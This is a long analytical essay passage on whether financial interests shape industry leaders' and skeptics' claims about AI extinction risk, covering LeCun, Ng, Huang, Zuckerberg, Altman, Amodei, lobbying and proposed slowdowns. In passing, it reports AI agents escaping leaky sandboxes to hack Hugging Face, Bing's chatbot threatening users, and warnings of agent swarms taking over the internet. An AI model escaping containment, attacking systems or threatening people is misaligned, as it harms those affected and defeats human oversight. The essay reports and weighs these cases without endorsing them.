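Meta's interest in the subject goes back almost as far. Garrison Lovely's 2024 article on the supposed Big Tech conspiracy retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought several Facebook researchers for support, including LeCun. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. So the company had a commercial reason to want the danger played down, and it wanted LeCun's help. This gives some support to the charge against industry skeptics, though Zuckerberg would naturally have picked people who were already skeptics.

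At a Meta event in June 2023, LeCun called it "just preposterous" to think that people might accidentally build a superintelligent AI that escaped their control, Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. His dispute with Tegmark and Hassabis followed in October. While still at Meta, he wrote that Dario Amodei, who warns about AI and keeps building it, must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or else suffer from a superiority complex, according to The Decoder.

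LeCun did not soften his view after leaving. In May 2026, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that he had called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong. In October he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that Amodei was "completely deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

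LeCun kept his view after leaving Meta, but how strongly that suggests he was sincere depends on whether his next job rewarded the same view. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener thinks it equally likely that LeCun believed what he said at Meta and that he said it to suit the company. If he believed it, he would repeat it after leaving with a probability of 0.95. If he did not, and his next job gave him no reason to care, he might still repeat it with a probability of 0.3, because changing his story would be embarrassing. Hearing him repeat it would then raise the listener's estimate that he is sincere from 50 to 76 per cent. But if the next job rewarded the same opinion, so that even an insincere LeCun would repeat it with a probability of 0.8, the estimate would rise only to 54 per cent.

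Working for twelve years at a company that wanted AI to look safe could also have changed what LeCun believes, and there is no reason to expect him to change his mind once Meta stopped paying him. His statements since leaving are strong evidence that he wasn't just saying what Meta wanted, but only weak evidence that the company didn't influence him.

One of his reasons has changed. In 2023 his confidence rested on people testing AI in sandboxes first. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was supposed to be keeping in sandboxes hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what they were asked, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed", and many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. That may be right, but it fits poorly with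 his 2023 argument, which depended on the people building AI being careful. Someone attached to a conclusion might well switch reasons like this, but so might someone who thinks, as LeCun does, that extinction would take far more capable systems than the ones that got out.

### A company that gains if language models fail

LeCun's next job did give him a financial stake in at least part of his opinion. He is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which Fortune (2025) described as trying to build "world models", systems that understand physics, remember and plan instead of predicting the next word. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and the investment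 office of Jeff Bezos. Whatever LeCun's share is, each one per cent of the company was worth about $45 million after that round.

AMI stands to gain if today's language models prove a dead end, because customers, engineers and investors would then look for alternatives. LeCun's doubts about those models also support his view of the risk, since a technology that cannot reach human-level intelligence is unlikely to overpower humanity.

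However, he held this opinion before he could profit from it. At the same Meta event in June 2023, he predicted that language models would be a passing fad. AMI did not exist yet, and Meta was spending heavily on its own Llama language models, so the remark is unlikely to have pleased the people selling them. He seems to have built the company on an opinion he already held. But he has far more to lose now by changing his mind than he did then, so his claim that language models lead nowhere is weaker evidence today than it was in 2023.

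It is harder to tell whether LeCun would gain financially from playing the danger up or down. In remarks published by the Singapore Economic Development Board, he described AMI's approach as "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. A company that sells a safer alternative would profit from alarm about its competitors' products. If LeCun were thinking only of AMI's sales, one might expect him to warn that language-model agents were out of control and that the world urgently needed a different kind of AI. He does criticize his competitors' engineering, but he refuses to say that it is leading to catastrophe. But general alarm about AI could also bring rules that covered AMI, and it might frighten off the investors a young company depends on.

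LeCun applies a simpler test to others. In the spring of 2026 he advised people, "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune (2026)). He was talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment, on which he thought people should ask economists. The same rule would exclude the chief executives who agree with him about extinction, and arguably LeCun himself, since he is an executive chairman.

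### Andrew Ng's investments

Andrew Ng, who accused large companies of creating fear to hold back open-source AI, has broader interests than LeCun. He runs AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies, and he founded the training company DeepLearning.AI and the computer-vision company LandingAI. He also co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and joined Amazon's board in 2024. Licensing would probably hurt AI Fund most, because it burdens startups most. It is less clear which way his Amazon seat might sway him, because Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, one of the companies whose warnings skeptics distrust.

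Ng's skepticism is older than most of these interests. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the problem was too remote to work on. AI Fund did not exist yet, but he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, so his is not an example of skepticism formed outside industry either.

Ng has also defended the view with a test anyone could check. In late 2023 he described in his newsletter, *The Batch*, how he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everybody. He gave the model a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. The model never used the function, however he phrased the request. This was an informal test of one model, and it provides little evidence about the agents of 2026, which work for long periods with real tools. But these weaknesses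 have nothing to do with Ng's investments.

### What the heads of the largest companies say

LeCun and Ng are scientists who also have business interests. The charge that industry plays the risk down applies more directly to its leaders. Lovely collected what many of them had said about extinction by December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology companies.

| Leader | What Lovely found |
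|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" in 2023 about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | In 2016, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman | In 2018, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped; repeated the point in 2023 |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Praised AI's benefits in a 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction |
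| Tim Cook, Apple | Asked about extinction in 2023, called for regulation and left the question unanswered |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | In 2023, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it |
| C. C. Wei, TSMC (makes most advanced AI chips) | No public statement |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | In 2023, named humanity losing control of the technology as a possible downside |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI | Had warned of existential risk for over a decade |

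Lovely concludes that these leaders generally dismiss the danger. His evidence is a little more mixed, since four of the nine dismissed it, three said nothing about it and two acknowledged it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, although his chief executive did not seem worried. Silence is also hard to interpret. Several people have reported that Larry Page, who co-founded Google, thinks AI may well replace humanity and regards attempts to prevent this as sentimental, but he rarely says so publicly.

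Since then, Huang has become much blunter. In July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and in September he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said the AI leaders who spread such stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but admitted that he did not know what those were (Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He did suggest that the companies wanted relief from the laws that already apply to them. He also said that predictions of doom "are hurtful" (Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*).

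Huang calls safety "paramount", but he treats it as a job for engineers and wants governments to regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical harm. A week after the CBS interview, Nvidia launched a platform for keeping AI agents under control, parts of which run on its own processors. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) points out that AI at full speed sells chips, but that fear of rogue agents would sell them too. Nvidia therefore does best if customers think agents are dangerous enough to need its platform, but governments don't think they are dangerous enough to slow AI down. This is roughly Huang's position, which is unsurprising given Nvidia's interests, though he may hold it because it is sensible.

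He also has a political reason to play the risk down. President Trump called the destruction of humanity by AI "a HOAX" that September, and Nvidia has needed the government's permission to sell advanced chips to China.

Zuckerberg's reasons have changed more than his conclusion. He no longer treats very powerful AI as remote. In July 2025 he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, in which he accepted that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. A year later, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) quoted him as saying that no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone at once. He developed the point that August in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which Mion (2026) summarised for Fox Business in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to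 put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. In the essay, he finds it surprising that talk among AI developers is "so filled with doom", and thinks the greater danger lies in concentrating the technology in a few hands. Meta plans to distribute it to billions of users.

In 2016 he dismissed fears of a takeover as hysteria, and in 2026 he held that superintelligence was a few years away but safe if companies like Meta spread it widely. Under either view, Meta would need little restraint. The change is easier to explain if his company's interests help shape his conclusions, although throughout his career he has also favoured putting technology in as many hands as possible.

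On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He added that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as reported by Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. At a Meta event three years earlier, LeCun had called loss of control preposterous. Wang's warning suggests that a senior job at Meta is not enough to make a person dismiss the idea. But the warning did not go against the company's interest. Zuckerberg (2026) had written on X in September that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing towards self-improvement, and that other laboratories could do the same. Wang was therefore warning of a danger that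 Meta said it was avoiding and that its rivals were courting.

Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in many AI startups, and he joined the board of what is now Meta in 2008. In 2023 he called the alarm over AI "hysterical" and said he had written his long essay defending AI because hysteria was engulfing policymaking (Fortune (2023)). In January 2026 a16z reissued a conversation about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). That May he still argued that AI's long-term effect would be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). In June he attributed many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity (Malice and Andreessen (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*).

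Andreessen's financial interest is the easiest to identify because his firm has stated it openly. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the number one threat to startups in *The Little Tech Agenda*. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen criticized people who warn about AI using an idea from the economic historian Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them for profit. The idea applies equally well to Andreessen's own side, since a professor who believes in open science and an investor in startups may oppose the same bill.

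### If fear paid, would more of them spread it?

Lovely collected these statements to test the theory that big technology companies promote fear of extinction for their own benefit. He reasons that if the fear benefited the companies, their leaders would be among the most eager to spread it. Most of the leaders dismiss it or avoid the subject, so he infers that it probably does not benefit the companies.

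The argument works against the broad theory that "Big Tech" as a whole invented the danger, but much less well against what LeCun and Ng alleged, because the companies on the list have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who builds AI. A licensing system that kept out new developers would leave it with fewer customers, and a limit on the size of training runs would directly reduce its sales. OpenAI or Anthropic might gain from the same licensing system if it protected them from cheaper competitors. Huang's contempt for talk of doom is evidence that fear is bad for a chip seller, or that Huang thinks so, but it is very weak evidence about whether fear is good for a company that sells access to a closed model. The leaders of the companies that LeCun accused do warn about extinction, as Lovely says at the outset.

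Microsoft and Amazon offer a better test. By late 2024 Microsoft had put more than $10 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon had put billions into Anthropic. If warnings of extinction had made OpenAI and Anthropic more valuable, Microsoft and Amazon, as their largest backers, would have shared in the gain. Yet Nadella sounded unworried, Bezos called the idea overhyped and Jassy left it out of his letter. This counts against the theory, but not decisively, because Microsoft and Amazon also sell AI products to cautious businesses and could leave the warnings to their partners while still sharing in any gain.

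Lovely's reasoning assumes that executives' public statements tend to follow their companies' interests. If they do, Huang and Zuckerberg would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real, and a listener should learn almost nothing from their dismissals. The catalogue is therefore better evidence that industry reassurance deserves little trust than that industry warnings are sincere, which limits its use in defending the warners.

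### Seventeen authors and five companies

The interests discussed so far have been easy to discover. Readers of Huang's remarks, for example, already know that he sells chips. Interests are more of a problem when readers cannot see them, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) documents such a case.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt policies that are hard to reverse. The researchers gave their university affiliations, but Casper and colleagues found that five of them also had ties, which the article did not mention, to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Of the other four, one had co-founded World Labs, one Together AI, one :probabl, and one both Databricks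 and Anyscale.

In October 2024 the authors added a note to the article, acknowledging that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities and saying that the piece reflected their personal views. The note did not identify those authors or name the companies, so a legislator who read it would know only that somebody had an interest. Casper and colleagues call this a failure to meet the standards of ethical disclosure. That seems fair, since the article set out to advise governments and naming the companies would have taken one line.

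It is less clear that the interests shaped the advice. The five made up less than a third of the authors, and Casper and colleagues report no company ties for the other twelve, who signed the same text. The article also called for a registry, incident reporting and outside testing of AI systems, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would not welcome. Some of the affiliations were well known in the field, if not to legislators.

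Casper and colleagues also make the broader accusation that calls for more evidence have often served to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations demanding better evidence before anyone acts, and invite the reader to guess who said them. One comes from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but people who were right to ask for more evidence would have used much the same words, so the resemblance cannot show that the AI skeptics are wrong or that industry is behind them. The paper is stronger on what companies do with evidence they already have. A company that withholds such evidence is badly placed to complain that there is not enough of it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in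 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

### Skeptics without company ties

Skeptics can fairly reply that many people with no stake in an AI company agree with them. These include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and Emily Bender, and it would be hard to argue that she works for the industry's benefit. In the surveys, academics were only slightly less skeptical than people in companies, and equally few in both groups named existential risk as their main worry. If company money were the main source of skepticism, academics would probably be much less skeptical than people in companies.

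The academics are not fully independent. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla that found most of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. But a past grant is a much smaller interest than a stake in a billion-dollar company, and many people who warn about AI risk have had such grants too.

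A more serious limit on the reply is that the independent skeptics often say something different from the executives. Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, nobody can put the risk at 20 per cent, and Huang cannot put it at zero, though he was speaking only of 2030, which makes his claim easier to defend. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects extinction by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he says that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and complains that fantasies about the end of the world have made the situation worse. A legislator could accept everything these people say about extinction and still vote for a strict law.

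Marcus is also a good example of how to treat an opponent's testimony. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In his reply, Marcus defended Coxon against people who were attacking his character. He accepted that Coxon was in a position to report what his former colleagues thought, but did not think this made him an authority on whether they were right.

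Skeptics also reply that people should judge their arguments, not their employers. This is fair, but some of the arguments are weak. Huang compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Cars became safer partly because engineers and governments could study millions of accidents, and partly because the law required seat belts and other safety features. The comparison is reassuring about dangers that cause many survivable accidents, but not about extinction.

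Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun also cannot see why anyone who believed that AI might destroy humanity would hurry to build it, and Huang and LeCun conclude that something is wrong with people who do both. The usual answer is that someone else will build it anyway, so it is better for careful people to get there first. That answer may be self-serving, but whether or not it is honest, the skeptics' argument is about the builders' motives, not the size of the danger.

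Zuckerberg's best argument, made in September 2026, is that every laboratory has good reason to make its models safe without being told to, because customers will not want agents that ignore their wishes and companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. This is probably true of ordinary failures. It is less convincing for an agent that serves its own customer well while harming someone else, because the customer may not mind. Liability is also an inadequate deterrent for the largest harms, since a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Anyone can check this with arithmetic, without knowing how much of Meta Zuckerberg owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the most its owners can expect to lose is $1 billion, so they might accept the risk for a gain far smaller than the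 expected damage.

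## Do company leaders warn of danger to win regulation or investment?

Huang said that the AI leaders who predict doom must have ulterior motives, but he could not say what they were. Some other critics say the companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Others say the warnings are advertising, because they imply that the models are powerful enough to be useful to customers. A third group says the companies want people to worry about extinction instead of the harm that AI already does.

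If a company warns of danger to shut out rivals, it would probably keep asking for strict rules once legislators start drafting them, and it would probably dislike exemptions for small developers. If it uses danger as advertising, it would probably sound most alarmed when it needs money. If it wants to distract people from present harms, it would probably fight laws on those harms and say little about them. One company could have all three motives, so evidence against one does not rule out the others.

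### Licences, lobbying and SB 1047

The best evidence that companies want to exclude rivals is Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. He said that a new agency should license any AI project above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. This was the kind of rule that Ng feared most. Altman also said that the law should not hold back small companies or open-source developers, and that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

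But OpenAI has mostly sought lighter regulation. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws. Two months later Altman, who had proposed licences in 2023, told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership.

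Several AI companies took positions on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta said it would discourage the release of open models. Anthropic asked for amendments limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After getting many of them, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

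Few startups could have reached the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs, so the bill would have been a poor way to get rid of them. A company that wanted to burden small developers would have asked for a lower threshold, but OpenAI wanted no state law at all. LeCun's accusation therefore fits badly with what OpenAI and Google did. Anthropic's lukewarm support is harder to interpret, because the bill might have caused more trouble for Meta's open models than for Anthropic's closed ones.

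Experts on AI policy also worried more about weak rules than strict ones. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Companies using policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those three interviewees doubted that it was a serious concern. One, an economist at a think tank, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other gave a reason that no longer holds, that AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products.

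Wei and colleagues also found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One would expect the reverse from a company using public fear to get strict rules. But a former congressional staffer described a subtler way to exclude competitors, in which a large company asks legislators to turn its existing practices into law. The company then spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. A threshold that exempts startups does not prevent this, because the competitors might be other large developers.

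In Europe, some of the lobbying came from supporters of open models. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Exempting open models can favour the firms that release them, just as licensing can favour other firms.

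A broader study of industry tactics found little sign of companies using fear of extinction to influence regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for 27 tactics that can lead to regulatory capture, and counted 249 instances. They also found 11 recurring arguments used to justify the tactics. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. None of the 11 was that AI might destroy humanity, even though the Reuters articles came from the months around three international AI summits, when extinction was often in the news.

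Birhane and colleagues' list of tactics includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them, so their annotators may have overlooked alarmism. The annotators also found the work hard. Working separately, two people chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles and no tactics in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

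### Sacks against Anthropic

Anthropic has supported binding rules more consistently than its rivals, so the charge of seeking to exclude competitors applies to it most directly. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, made the charge on 14 October 2025 in response to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of the technology. Sacks wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt startups. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, questioned the motives of AI safety groups the same week.

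Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had backed, exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million. He also said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

His answer deals with the accusation about startups but not with the subtler kind of exclusion. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing such plans, so it could comply with little extra effort. Meta or xAI could also comply with little effort, though, and a rule that competitors can satisfy by publishing a document does little to exclude them.

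In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. He disputed the report, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. The White House had given him waivers to work on AI policy despite his holdings. Stakes in hundreds of AI companies would give anyone a reason to object to state AI laws, whether or not Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture.

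The two sides then put money into the 2026 midterm elections. According to Birhane and colleagues, Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies" through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums. The best known, Leading the Future, first targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored a New York safety law for the largest developers. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, although AI did not seem to decide many races.

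Brockman was paying to defeat supporters of rules that would bind his own company, OpenAI, but not startups. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders as a group are frightening people to get regulation. Anthropic's $20 million is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish to exclude competitors, so it is weak evidence for either.

### Does danger sell?

The idea that warnings are advertising is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, because it feared misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model that November. According to Alexander, Amodei, who worked there at the time, kept insisting to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release, which would be strange if the caution was only for show.

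If warnings of danger attract investment, we would expect leaders to give more of them as their companies need more money. The table shows what Altman and Amodei have said over 13 years.

| Date | Speaker | Position at the time | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Amodei | Not working in technology | Debated strategy on superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others |
| February 2015 | Altman | About to co-found OpenAI | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
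| July 2017 | Amodei | Researcher at OpenAI | Feared an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate |
| May 2023 | Both | Chief executives | Signed the *Statement on AI Risk* |
| November 2023 | Altman | Chief executive | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| September 2024 | Altman | Chief executive | Wrote an essay on AI's future that did not mention extinction |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Chief executive | Wrote 14,000 words on how good AI could be |
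| January 2026 | Amodei | Chief executive | Wrote 20,000 words, mostly on the dangers |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Chief executive | Asked for mandatory tests and government power to block releases |
| September 2026 | Both | Chief executives | Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman agreed |

The advertising theory predicts the opposite of what happened in 2023 and 2024. Altman became more cheerful as his company grew. He published his September 2024 essay nine days before OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion, an odd time to leave out danger if he thought it attracted investors. According to Lovely, Amodei wrote his optimistic essay that October partly to counter his reputation as a doomer, so he apparently saw that reputation as a liability.

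The claim that company leaders warn of danger to win regulation or investment has more support in 2026. Amodei's January essay imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted 12 times. Quartz thought the essay also worked as a positioning statement, which is understandable because the phrase makes the technology sound both frightening and worth paying for. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) valued the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

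The June essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was less useful as an advertisement. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises its main proposal, which is based on US aircraft certification. Outside testers would check every model above a computing threshold for risks such as bioweapons and loss of control, and the government could block an unsafe release. Investors might like hearing that Anthropic's models are powerful, but they would be unlikely to want officials to have the power to stop their sale.

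By September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that the company did not need a new marketing department because it already had one, called "existential risk". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. It had also just had two consecutive profitable quarters.

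Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* calls it the largest initial public offering ever and reports that the banks handling it were collecting $550 million in fees. Two months of talk about extinction evidently did not frighten investors away, but it may not have attracted them either, because a company growing so fast would probably have found buyers whatever its chief executive wrote. Critics mention only one market reaction to the September warnings, a fall in AI stocks.

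### Distraction from present harms

AlgorithmWatch argues that fear of extinction helped the industry most in Europe. In 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act threatened the companies' profits. Then executives started talking about the end of civilisation. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence from the *Statement on AI Risk* in a speech, moments before she praised voluntary rules that the industry had helped design. AlgorithmWatch says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. It compares the executives' warnings with Musk's 2013 plan for a hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, which it says he promoted to stop a high-speed railway in California.

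The Act itself does not fit this account well. The version negotiators agreed on in December 2023 kept the rules on uses such as hiring and policing, where discrimination is a worry. It also added duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such duties. Fear of extreme risks seems to have led to more obligations for the largest companies. When European officials later set out to simplify the Act, they mostly talked about competitiveness, which is one of the most common arguments in Birhane and colleagues' sample.

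Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. A few headlines may not have the same effect as years of coverage, and the result may not hold for legislators, who have limited time for AI. Even so, the study is direct evidence against the distraction theory, whose supporters have mostly relied on the timing of the warnings.

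The timing of the warnings was convenient in 2026 as well. Lennard (2026) observed in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the September warnings came while opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the warnings misdirection and complained that Altman and Amodei spoke like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. But he also mentioned that Anthropic published a report that month on criminals and foreign agents who had used its models to help design bombs and pathogens. A company trying to hide present harms would not usually publish a list of them, although these were harms caused by customers who misused its models. Data centres and job losses result more directly from the company's own decisions. Amodei's June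 essay proposed wage insurance and better tracking of job losses, but its remedies leave Anthropic free to sell the products that displace workers.

Wei and colleagues offer better support for a broader version of the theory, that companies try to choose what policymakers discuss, with extinction as only one possible subject. In 15 of their 17 interviews, experts named this agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence. One expert said that attention to text and image generators had allowed police and military uses to be ignored. Another described companies holding workshops to frame which harms mattered. But the arguments the experts had heard most were about beating China and protecting innovation.

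### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower improvement of the most capable models. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within hours, according to Trent.

Agreeing to a joint slowdown may cost a company nothing, so the number of leaders who support one may be less impressive than it seems. Suppose two companies can each spend $10 billion to train their next model. If both do, they share the market as before, and each is $10 billion poorer. If only one does, it takes $15 billion of profit from the other and ends up $5 billion ahead. Whatever the other does, each company is better off training, so both train, even though both would prefer that neither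 did. An enforceable agreement not to train would save each of them $10 billion, even if AI were safe.

Dayen (2026) makes this charge in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, saying that a slowdown is in the financial interest of Anthropic and OpenAI. To agree on a slowdown, the companies would need an antitrust exemption, because competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. But companies would need one whether they wanted to prevent a catastrophe or form a cartel. The terms of the agreement would be better evidence of their motives, especially whether outsiders could inspect it and whether it restricted anything besides spending, such as prices.

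Karpf applies a simpler test in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he observes that Amodei was very worried about the dangers but not worried enough to delay the share offering. This is awkward for Amodei. He could reply that the money pays for safety research and keeps a careful company in the lead, but a less careful company would say the same.

The terms of the offering weaken the founders' financial motive but strengthen their interest in power over the company. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and that they could do so without losing control of a holding that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. If they keep the pledge, they have less to gain personally from a high share price, but they retain their power over the company and a stake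 that is still enormous by ordinary standards.

### Is a six-week delay a costly signal?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January. Its rivals had not agreed to do the same. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that Anthropic was moving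 a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

In the example with two companies, a company would lose $10 billion by training and $15 billion by stopping alone. Delaying alone is therefore a better test of a company's sincerity than calling for everyone to stop. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

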